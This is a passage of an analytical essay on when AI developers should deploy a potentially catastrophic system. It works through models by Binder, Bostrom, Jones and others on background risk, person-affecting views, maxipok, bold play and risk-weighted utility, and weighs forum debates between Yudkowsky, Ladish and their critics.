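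The same reasoning limits how long a developer should wait. Deploying in year t can succeed only if humanity survives until then, so the chance of success cannot exceed the chance of survival. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than a 50% chance of surviving 700 years, so a developer whose system already has a 50% chance of success should never wait that long.

The recommendation to deploy at a 99% risk of failure assumes that the years before deployment have no value. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years without the system. Deploying gives up those years for a 1% chance of success, which raises expected value only if success is worth more than 100,000 years of civilization as it is now. Many people who care about the distant future would say it is, but someone who cares mainly about the next few generations would refuse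 to deploy.

The result also requires the danger to last forever unless the system ends it. As with Thorstad's time of perils, the answer can change if the danger would pass anyway. Suppose the background risk starts at 0.1% a year but falls by 1% of its value each year as institutions improve. The total risk over all future time is then about 10%, so if humanity could achieve its potential without the system, it should never deploy one whose risk stays at 20%.

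### Actors with more to fear

Binder also points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or the survival of their ideals, than about humanity's. A government that fears losing a nuclear war faces a higher hazard than humanity does, because a war could destroy one country without ending the species. If it uses its own hazard in the formula, it will accept a higher deployment risk than is best for everyone.

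Suppose humanity's background risk is 0.1% a year but the government estimates its own at 1%. With the same system as in the table, the government will deploy after 17 years at a risk of 9%, although humanity would do best to wait 39 years. This lowers humanity's chance of success from 95% to 89%. A company might make a similar mistake if it treats losing its lead or going bankrupt as the end of the world.

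According to Binder, this could make publishing safety research dangerous. If a new technique reduces the deployment risk from 15% to 8%, the government will deploy at once, even though humanity's limit is 1%. Without the technique, it would have waited about five years and then deployed at 9%, a higher risk. Publication therefore does harm only if something else would have changed during those years, such as the threat of war passing or a more careful developer finishing first.

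### When waiting changes the value of success

Binder treats every success as equally good. He didn't extend the model to expected value, but one can do so by letting K, the value of the future if deployment succeeds, change with the date. If catastrophe is worth zero, deploying in year t has an expected value of S(t)(1 − x(t))K(t). If waiting raises K at a rate g, this improvement offsets part of the background hazard, and the developer should deploy when

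x = (μ − g)/(μ − g + λ), for g below μ.

Suppose the background risk is 30% a year, and governments are using the delay to negotiate a fairer division of power, which raises K by 5% a year. The acceptable deployment risk falls from 75% to about 71%, a small change given that K would double in 14 years at that rate. If waiting instead lowered K by 5% a year, perhaps because a dictator was consolidating power, the acceptable risk would rise to 78%.

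The same improvement matters far more when the world is fairly safe. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, raising K by 0.05% a year halves the acceptable risk, from 1% to 0.5%. If K rises by 0.1% a year or more, the developer should keep waiting until it stops rising, even if the system is already perfectly safe. After that, Binder's original formula applies again. A developer can therefore mostly ignore the growth in K in an emergency, but not when there are decades to prepare.

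### Counting everyone who could ever live

Waiting could also lower K because unused stars burn out. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. If computers around each star could run 10²⁵ human minds, settling the supercluster a century later would lose the potential for about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ every second. Even if only biological humans were possible, with 10 billion living around each star, the loss would be more than 10 trillion potential lives a second.

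Bostrom would accept a 10-million-year delay to cut existential risk by one percentage point, which implies that waiting lowers K by only about one part in a billion each year. The figures above are therefore a weaker argument for deploying as soon as possible than they seem.

If there were no background risk, a developer who counted every future person equally should wait until the deployment risk fell to about one in 100 million. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, that would take about 177 years, far less than 10 million years.

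The background risk makes a much larger difference. If it is 0.1% a year, waiting ten years lowers humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point. A one-point reduction in deployment risk would then justify a wait of about ten years, rather than the 10 million in *Astronomical Waste*. Someone who accepts everything in that paper could still favor early deployment if they thought the present situation was dangerous enough.

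Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from settling space, extinction would deprive each existing person of about 40 years of life. Bostrom called this a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people alive today would live long enough to benefit, and the benefit to them could be enormous.

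### Counting only people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out in detail how much risk someone with a person-affecting view should accept. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country is today. At that death rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

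(1 − x) × 1400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success only raised that from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

The calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety improves. People die at a rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year before the launch and 1/1400 a year after a successful one. With m₀ and m₁ for these two death rates, and r for the continuous rate at which the launch risk falls, the best time to launch is when

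x = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

This is almost the same as Binder's formula, except that the background hazard is ordinary deaths instead of extinction. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times that Bostrom calculated.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% | Initial risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
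| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, but it can also be short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. If the initial risk is 50% and falls 10% a year, people alive today would do best to wait 9.4 years and then accept a risk of about 19%. In Binder's example with a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait was 39 years and the final risk was 1%.

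People alive today also have different interests from one another. Under the same formula, with progress of 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should accept a launch risk of about 48%, and someone with 60 years left should accept about 13%. Bostrom notes that poor or unhappy people also have less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favor an earlier launch.

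Discounting, or giving less weight to later benefits, can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With progress of 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from about 19% to 15% if life after the launch is longer but no better, because much of the benefit is centuries away. If life would be vastly better, the acceptable risk rises to as much as 34%, because an impatient person wants the improvement to start soon.

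### Very large benefits

One might expect an enormous benefit to justify launching at almost any risk. This is true if the only alternative is never launching: with a lifespan of a million years instead of 1,400, the 97% threshold would rise above 99.99%. But it isn't true if people can wait for a safer system. As life after the launch gets longer, m₁ approaches zero and the formula becomes

x = m₀/(m₀ + r).

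With progress of 10% a year, this is 19.2%, compared with 18.6% for a lifespan of 1,400 years. A larger benefit raises the value of launching either today or next year, so it does little to change which is better. The choice depends mainly on the chance of living to receive the benefit. Bostrom found the same effect for quality of life. If life after the launch were 1,000 or 10,000 times better, he wrote, the main concern would be "maximizing the chance of actually reaching the post-AGI era".

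For people alive today, maximizing expected value leads to nearly the same deployment date as maximizing the probability of success. This holds when the benefit of success is much larger than anything people could enjoy while waiting, and when waiting doesn't change its size. If people value their later centuries less than their next few decades, the best wait is somewhat longer.

### Pausing at the last stage

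Safety research may also speed up once people have a finished system to study, so Bostrom models a burst of progress when AGI becomes available. In one version, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. He summarizes the strategy of developing AGI quickly and then pausing before deployment as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his model, the best pause is often between a few months and a few years.

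The first half of this advice is more controversial. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years to build, during which safety research would reduce a 50% launch risk by 5% a year. If the developer can speed up as much as it likes, the best plan for people alive today is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch risk would be about 26%, compared with about 16% if the developer took the full ten years and then paused for just as long. The faster plan adds about ten percentage points of extinction risk to bring the benefits forward by ten years. By the values in *Astronomical Waste*, this would be a terrible trade unless waiting was itself very dangerous.

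Bostrom also considers what happens if the developer doesn't know how risky its system is but can test it. He assumes the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. Just before the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%.

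The best plan is then to choose the launch date based on the test results instead of fixing it in advance. If AGI is available now and progress later slows to 5% a year, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress slows only to 10% a year, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the launch risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People alive today gain from the earlier launch, but humanity's chance of survival would fall unless waiting two more years carried an extinction risk of at least about 1.5%. Better tests don't necessarily make catastrophe less likely, because developers can use them to justify launching sooner.

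All these models treat the launch date as something people can choose. Bostrom warns that real pauses could go wrong in many ways. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

For anyone who counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe, that last danger adds to the background risk in Binder's model. If a pause has a 1% chance each year of becoming permanent, a background risk of 0.1% a year rises to 1.1%, and the acceptable deployment risk rises from 1% to about 10%. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, so his list is a reason to design a pause carefully but doesn't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He is more favorable to a leading developer using up its lead on safety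 work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up.

### The objections

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objected in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom ignores future generations and most of what living people want. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young might accept an earlier one to save their grandparents. But his argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

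Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. One reader who tested the model supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect everyone who comes later. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the launch risk would fall from 19% to about 6%. They can reduce the risk this much because delaying slightly past the date that maximizes their own life expectancy shortens it very little.

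A commenter on the forum version of the paper thought that the starting assumption decided the answer. If only living people matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal, they should take large risks to build it. By the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on any faint hope of immortality. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a group in a "moral parliament", and that it is worth working out what each part implies.

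He added in the same discussion that governments act more as if only their present citizens matter than as if all possible future people count equally. This is probably right, but it doesn't support the model very strongly because, as the commenter replied, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

Another reader pointed out that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. But it would leave survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about future generations should consider the gamble even worse. Bostrom replied that he had never offered 97% as an acceptable risk. It is only the level of risk below which launching would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions,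 and the later models include some of what the simple one leaves out. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same.

This answers the charge that he recommended a 97% risk, but under the later models, launching can still be the best choice at risks most people would find shocking. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch for people alive today is when the risk is still about 32%.

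Haggstrom also wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, and complained that Bostrom never mentions consent. In the surgery comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation. Bostrom told another critic that one can analyze the patient's options without taking the decision away from them. That is a good defense of the calculations, but they don't give a developer permission to deploy. Even if a launch would raise everyone's life expectancy, people might reasonably refuse to let a company take that risk for them.

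Other readers objected that the paper gives too little weight to other ways of extending life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for AI. In the version where AGI is available now and later progress is 5% a year, an initial risk of 50% justifies a pause of 1.3 years. Bostrom calculates that if medicine had already reduced death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or about 15 years with a lower discount rate. Developing such treatments would therefore make a slower approach to AI easier to support for people who care only about their own generation.

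### Whose welfare counts

Deciding whose welfare to count can change the launch date more than choosing between maxipok and expected value. The table shows the highest acceptable launch risk if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year. It assumes a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year for humanity, Bostrom's death rates for people alive now, and the tiny loss from delay in *Astronomical Waste*. For people alive now, success means living to see a safe launch.

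| Whose welfare counts | Maximizing the chance of success | Maximizing expected value |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| Everyone who could ever live | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Changing the decision rule moves the acceptable risk by less than one percentage point, while changing whose welfare counts moves it by about 18 points. Two developers who both maximize expected value and agree about every probability might still launch decades apart if they count different people's welfare.

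The choice of rule would matter more if waiting greatly improved the future that a successful launch would bring. In an emergency, it would matter less whose welfare is counted. For example, if rivals' systems created a 30% chance of extinction every year, ordinary deaths would add little to the danger of waiting, and the acceptable risk would be about 74% for humanity as a whole and 75% for people alive now.

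## Why an all-or-nothing goal can favour gambling

A soccer team losing a knockout match 1–0 with a minute left will often send its goalkeeper forward to join the attack. This makes conceding a second goal more likely, but losing 2–0 is no worse than losing 1–0. Maxipok treats catastrophes the same way. Because it counts all failures as equally bad, it implies that a developer that expects to fail should choose a plan that risks a worse catastrophe if that plan makes success even slightly more likely.

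### How spread changes the chance of success

Suppose the outcome is acceptable only if one number, such as the reliability of people's control over an AI system, reaches a target t. If a plan's result follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation σ, which measures its spread, the plan succeeds with probability

P = Φ((m − t)/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. The table shows the effect of doubling the spread.

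| Average result | Chance of success, σ = 1 | Chance of success, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units below target | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 units below | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| 2 units below | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| On target | 50% | 50% |
| 2 units above | 97.7% | 84.1% |

A developer whose plan falls two units short of the target on average can raise its chance of success from 2.3% to 15.9% by switching to a plan that is equally good on average but twice as unpredictable. Even if the unpredictable plan is half a unit worse on average, it succeeds 10.6% of the time. The steadier plan is the better choice only if the unpredictable one falls more than four units short on average. For a developer whose plan is two units above the target on average, doubling the unpredictability cuts the chance of success from 97.7% to 84.1%. Maxipok therefore favors risk when a developer expects to miss the target, but caution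 when it expects to exceed it.

Someone who valued each unit of the result equally would ignore the spread and refuse to give up half a unit. But a person maximizing the expected value of the future may make the same choice as someone following maxipok, because the future's value may depend only on whether the result reaches the target. The two rules can still lead to different choices if the wild plan's failures would be worse, as in the earlier choice between deploying and waiting.

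The bell curve also makes gambling look better than it often is, because it assumes that surprises are as likely to help as to hurt and that any result is possible. A plan that falls either one or three units short of the goal has more spread than one that always falls two units short, but neither can succeed.

### Bold play

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied gamblers with a fixed target in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. Suppose a gambler has $25 and needs $100. Each bet pays even money, but the gambler wins only 40% of the time. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy does better than "bold play", which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The gambler stakes $25, then $50, and has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of winning both bets and reaching $100.

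| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching $100 |
|---|---|
| $1 | About 6 in 100 trillion |
| $5 | 0.2% |
| $25 | 12.3% |
| As much as is useful | 16% |

Small bets do badly because they require staking more money in total, and the casino keeps an average of 20 cents of every dollar staked. The gambler ends with either $100 or nothing, so the chance of success is the average final sum divided by $100, and staking as little as possible in total maximizes it. With bold play, the gambler stakes $45 on average (the first $25, plus $50 in the 40% of cases that reach a second bet). This costs $9 on average and leaves an average of $16. With $25 bets, the gambler stakes about $63 on average. Someone maximizing expected money would not play at all, since keeping the $25 is better than an average of $16.

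If the gambler won 60% of the bets instead, $1 bets would be better than bold play, succeeding more than 99.99% of the time rather than 36%. In a fair game, the gambler would have a 25% chance with either strategy. Bold play is therefore right when each bet is unfavorable, and being far from the target isn't enough to justify it.

A developer's position resembles the first gambler's when waiting adds danger faster than research removes it, which is also when deploying is the better choice in Binder's model. But unlike the gambler, whose odds stay at 40% whatever the stake, a developer that acts boldly by skipping safety tests makes its own odds worse.

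### Safety first

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a goal for investors that is closely related to maxipok in his 1952 article "Safety First and the Holding of Assets". Roy's investor wants to minimize the chance that a return falls to some disastrous level d or lower. If the investor knows only the mean m and standard deviation σ of the return, and m is above d, Chebyshev's inequality limits this chance to at most σ²/(m − d)². The investor should therefore minimize this limit by choosing the asset with the highest (m − d)/σ, the same ratio as in the bell-curve formula.

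Suppose a 10% loss would be disastrous. One asset returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, so its ratio is 2. Another returns 6% with a standard deviation of 5%, so its ratio is 3.2. Roy's investor takes the second asset and gives up some expected return for safety.

People usually associate safety-first rules with caution because most investors expect to stay well above the level of disaster, so extra spread can only hurt them. If every available asset had an average return below that level, Chebyshev's bound would no longer help. But if returns followed a bell curve, the investor should still choose the highest ratio, which could mean buying the most volatile asset.

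### The case for high-variance plans

Startup founders follow similar reasoning when their company will run out of money before it makes a profit. According to a well-known story, FedEx's founder, Frederick Smith, took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which covered a $24,000 fuel bill and kept the company running for another week. The $5,000 could not have paid the bill, so FedEx had little to lose by gambling it. But people tell the story because Smith won. If he had lost, the damage would have fallen mainly on FedEx, its staff and its creditors, whereas a failed gamble with dangerous AI could kill people who never thought their position was desperate.

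In the forum post *AGI Timelines in Governance*, simeon_c (2022) gave a 75% probability that the best AI policy strategies will have more variance if AGI arrives before 2030 than if it arrives later. In the comments, simeon_c gave the example of a funder deciding whether to support a good but not ideal project. A funder with decades to spare can wait a few years for better founders, but one with little time may do better to accept the extra risk. simeon_c thought people in AI governance were too cautious for short timelines, but accepted that more variance was not good advice for everyone.

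One reader replied that "plays for variance" tend to look good only to people who are overconfident about when AGI will arrive. The bell-curve example supports this worry. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether it is two units below the target or two units above, and doubling the spread would also lower its average result by half a unit. Doing so would raise its chance of success by about 8 percentage points if it is below the target, but lower it by about 20 points, from 97.7% to 77.3%, if it is above. It should gamble only if it is at least 71% sure that it is below the target.

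simeon_c answered that large funders should plan for the full range of dates, but that individuals and small organizations usually can't afford to and should choose one date to aim for. This is reasonable for someone choosing a research project. A company deciding whether to take a risk with everyone's lives has much more reason to consider the possibility that it has misjudged the situation.

The forum essay *Success without dignity* disputes the assumption that humanity is far behind. Its author can imagine humanity avoiding catastrophe without a very competent response, partly through luck, and argues that "every bit of improvement in the situation helps our odds". If so, steady work helps much more than gambling. When the average outcome is at the target, doubling the spread of outcomes leaves the chance of success at 50%, while improving the average by one unit raises it to 84%. When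 the average is four units below the target, the same improvement raises the chance only from 0.003% to 0.13%, while doubling the spread raises it to 2.3%.

### When one success is enough and when one failure is too many

Whether variance helps also depends on how people's efforts combine. Suppose ten independent teams are looking for a way to make AI safe, each team's work falls two units short of success on average, and one success would be enough for everyone. With a standard deviation of 1, at least one team has a 21% chance of succeeding. With a standard deviation of 2, the chance is 82%. Funders should welcome unusual research ideas here, provided that the failures do no harm.

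The same increase in variance that helped the researchers can make a catastrophe much more likely when AI systems are deployed. Suppose ten companies each release a powerful system, and one unsafe system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the systems are two units above the safety target on average, the chance that all ten are safe is 79% with a standard deviation of 1 but only 18% with a standard deviation of 2.

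This also weakens the case for gambling by a company that thinks it is losing. If it has a 10% chance of keeping control of its system, and four rivals take independent gambles with the same odds, the chance that all five keep control is one in 100,000. The bold-play result doesn't cover situations in which one gambler's loss can ruin all the others.

### Yudkowsky's warning about desperate plans

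Although Yudkowsky thinks humanity has almost no chance of survival, he argued strongly against wild gambles in an essay dated April 1, 2022, usually known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that people should aim to help humanity "die with dignity", by which he meant raising its chance of survival even if that chance stays close to zero. The essay's date and ending left it unclear whether he was joking, but he had made most of the same points before.

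He was especially critical of people who choose a clever scheme and assume it will work because otherwise everyone dies. Someone who does this once will probably do it again when they next get bad news. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true, it has at most a 0.1% chance of working, even if it looks excellent to someone who has accepted all three.

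Yudkowsky also thought that surprises in difficult engineering are mostly bad. When designers are badly wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes sooner than they feared rather than reaching its destination on half the fuel. He expected AI alignment to be worse in this respect, and claimed that a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working in such an untested field has essentially no chance. His estimate is a rough judgment, but a developer relying on bold play needs to know its odds of success, and is likely to overestimate them in this way.

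Yudkowsky argued that bad surprises matter even if humanity seems doomed, because survival, if it happens, will probably come from an opportunity that nobody has predicted. People will be able to use it only if they still have resources, an accurate view of the world and the trust of others. A desperate scheme can deprive them of all three. For example, researchers who exaggerated the chances of success to attract money would struggle to persuade anyone that a real opportunity had arrived.

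He concluded that his pessimism made him relatively safe to be around, because he saw no reason to violate his ethics for a plan that would fail anyway. One commenter objected that if survival matters above everything else, people should break ordinary moral rules to improve the odds by even one in 100,000. If maxipok were the only rule, the commenter would be right whenever the improvement was real. But no one can estimate the effects of fraud or violence that precisely, and a loss of trust could easily lower the odds by more than one in 100,000. Bostrom also never offered maxipok as a replacement for the rest of ethics.

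### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, agreed with much of this but found the language of dying discouraging. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrowed a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose if they try to limit the damage. They do better to work out which cards could still win the game (their "outs") and play as though they will draw one.

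Ladish did not mean that people should bet everything on one unlikely scheme, and he wrote that his advice "doesn't give you license to execute bad plans". He knew of no reliable out for AI, so he thought playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them, for instance by searching for new alignment methods or policies that slow the race. He also thought it legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts probably wouldn't succeed.

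Several readers replied that the analogy fails because people in the real world cannot count their outs, as card players often can. Someone following the advice will play to the outs they have noticed and may ruin ones they have not. One reader added that ordinary good play is usually best if one of the outs is that the next few turns go better than expected.

Suppose the routes to an acceptable outcome that a developer knows about give humanity a 1% chance, and those it hasn't thought of give another 4%. A drastic plan that doubles the first figure and halves the second lowers humanity's chances from 5% to 4%, but to the developer it will seem to double them. A plan that keeps many possibilities open is therefore better than it looks to someone who counts only the routes they know about.

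Another reader worried that a hundred people without shared leadership, each pursuing whatever path to success they thought remained, would work at cross-purposes. One group might try to slow all the leading companies while another tried to help the most careful one win. Pursuing both plans at once might leave neither with any chance, even if each could have had some chance alone.

Ladish was more worried that people would stop looking for good plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism had hurt their motivation. Ladish also suggested that people drawn to destructive plans are usually bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That example is only partly reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people. One of his critics pointed out that it is much easier to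 invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so even if the advice helped most readers, the harm done by a few who misunderstood it could outweigh the benefit.

### Log-odds and maxipok

Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity in log-odds. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, doubling the odds adds one "bit". Going from a 1% to about a 2% chance of survival adds one bit, and so does going from 50% to about 67%.

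This scale helps people who disagree about the danger to compare projects. Suppose one person thinks humanity has a 1% chance of survival and another thinks it has an 80% chance, and they agree that a project would double the odds. The first person expects the project to raise the chance by about one percentage point, to 2%, and the second expects it to raise the chance by about nine, to 89%. Both can agree that the project is worth one bit, even though they expect different gains in probability.

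If each option has a single known probability of success, ranking options by log-odds gives the same order as maxipok, because log-odds rise with probability. The rankings can differ when someone is unsure of the probability and averages the log-odds of the possibilities. Suppose one option gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give 0.1% or 1%. The second gives 0.55% overall, so it ranks higher under maxipok. But its average log-odds are about −8.3 bits, the same as for a known chance of about 0.32%, compared with −7.6 bits for the first option. Someone maximizing average log-odds would therefore choose the first option, despite its lower overall probability of survival.

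A developer that maximizes average log-odds of survival might avoid useful information. Suppose humanity's chance is 0.5%, and a free test will show that it is either 0.1% or 0.9%, with equal probability. If the test shows 0.9%, the developer can use what it has learned to raise the chance to 1%. Running the test therefore replaces a 0.5% chance with an even split between 0.1% and 1%. This raises the overall chance of survival to 0.55% but lowers the average log-odds.

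Under maxipok, a developer should run this test. Free information cannot lower its best available chance of success, because it could ignore the result and act as it would have anyway. The information could still do harm if it changed what rivals did. A commenter who pointed out this problem with averaging log-odds noted that the preferred option can also depend on when the uncertainty is resolved, even though the overall chance of survival stays the same.

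Averaging log-odds can also change which projects look important. Suppose a researcher gives 90% probability to a pessimistic view, on which humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, and 10% to a more hopeful view, on which it is 50%. One project would double the odds of survival if the pessimistic view is right, and another would raise the chance from 50% to 60% if the hopeful view is right. Neither would have any effect otherwise. The first project adds 0.9 bits of log-odds on average and the second about 0.06. But the second raises the overall probability of survival by one percentage point, about 11 times as much as the first.

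The researcher who chooses the second project still gives the hopeful view only its 10% probability. This differs from the wishful thinking that Yudkowsky warned about, which would mean treating that view as certain because nothing can be done if it is false.

Yudkowsky's reply to his critics removes much of the conflict. He said that log-odds are a guide for short-term decisions while the chance of success is still very low, and that over the long term people should maximize the probability itself. He compared this to a gambler who bets only part of their money because they expect more opportunities later. Such a gambler would refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of losing it all. The comparison supports small improvements while there is time for more, but it gives a developer making the last decision no reason to prefer a 0.5% chance to a 0.55% chance.

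## Attitudes to risk and very large upsides

A developer's attitude to risk makes no difference in the simplest version of the choice between deploying and waiting, where every option leads either to a good future or to extinction, and the value of each outcome is the same whichever option the developer picks. Cautious and risk-seeking developers will both want the highest chance of the good future, so both will rank the options by P, as maxipok does. If deploying has a 5% chance of success and waiting has a 2% chance, even an extremely cautious developer should deploy.

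This is true of any rule that depends only on the probability of each outcome and ranks a higher chance of the better one above a lower chance. Attitudes to risk start to matter when there is a third possible outcome. Suppose the best future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a worldwide halt would guarantee a modest future worth 0.3. Deploying has a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction.

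| Rule | Score for the halt | Score for deploying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.30 | 0.50 | Deploy |
| Expected square root of value | 0.55 | 0.50 | Halt |
| Risk-weighted value, with r(p) = p² | 0.30 | 0.25 | Halt |
| Maxipok, if 0.3 is acceptable | 100% | 50% | Halt |
| Maxipok, if 0.3 is not acceptable | 0% | 50% | Deploy |

The second and third rules are both ways of being cautious, but they rest on different ideas about what is wrong with a gamble.

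### Four kinds of caution

The square-root rule reflects diminishing value. A future four times as good counts only twice as much, so the step from 0.3 to 1 matters less than the step from 0 to 0.3. Someone using this rule is maximizing expected utility.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people can be cautious for another reason. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains her theory with the example of a birdwatcher called Sheila. At one nature reserve, Sheila is certain to see 49 new species. At another, she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but it seems quite reasonable for Sheila to choose the first. Diminishing value can't be her reason, because she enjoys every new species equally, however many she has already seen.

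In Buchak's theory, Sheila gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. Suppose an option has three possible outcomes with values u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)·(u₃ − u₂).

The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so the second reserve scores 25 and Sheila goes to the first.

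People's actual choices give some evidence for this theory. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility cannot justify both preferences, whatever utilities are assigned to the sums of money, because both choices depend only on whether a 10% chance of $5 million is better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Buchak's rule can justify both. For example, if $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million and r(p) = p², the certain $1 million scores 1 and the first gamble 0.99, while the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012.

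The two kinds of caution are hard to tell apart in simpler cases. When an option gives a future worth K with probability P and extinction otherwise, its score is P·√K under the square-root rule and P²·K under the risk-weighted rule. The second score is the square of the first, so both rules rank such options in the same order.

With r(p) = pᵏ, a larger k means more caution. Ranking options by Pᵏ·K is the same as ranking them by P·K^(1/k). As k grows, K^(1/k) approaches 1 for every option, leaving only P. In the earlier choice between a 5% chance of success from deploying and a 2% chance from waiting, someone maximizing expected value would wait if success after waiting were more than 2.5 times as good. With k = 2 it would have to be more than 6.25 times as good, and with k = 3 almost 16 times. So if nothing is worse than extinction, an extremely cautious person will behave like someone following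 maxipok who accepts any future better than extinction.

Other people are averse to achieving nothing. Suppose a philanthropist thinks humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 100. One project would make that future 1% better if it happens, and another would raise its probability to 52%. The first adds 0.5 to expected value and the second adds 2. But the second has a 98% chance of making no difference, so if the philanthropist applies r(p) = p² to the difference they make, it scores 0.04 and the first project scores 0.25. If they applied the same function to how the world turns out, the second project would score much higher than the first. Aversion to making no difference is therefore a poor guide for someone who cares about humanity's future and not about their own part in it.

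A fourth kind of caution, usually called ambiguity aversion, is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Suppose good evidence puts the chance of success from waiting at 10%, while the chance from deploying is equally likely to be 2% or 24%. Deploying has the higher overall probability, at 13%, so maxipok favors it. Someone who judges each option by its lowest plausible probability will wait. The two rules can disagree even when there are only two outcomes, because the second doesn't reduce each option to a single overall probability. But ambiguity aversion favors waiting only if the chance of success from waiting is better understood. If that chance could be anywhere between 1% and 19%, the same person should deploy, and forecasts of what rivals will do are rarely more certain than that.

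### Growth, curvature and extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how the diminishing value of extra consumption affects the risk people should accept from AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024). He uses a number called γ to measure how fast that value falls. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however much people consume.

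In his first model, using a powerful AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans behave as though a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%. As people get richer, they value life more, and they should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

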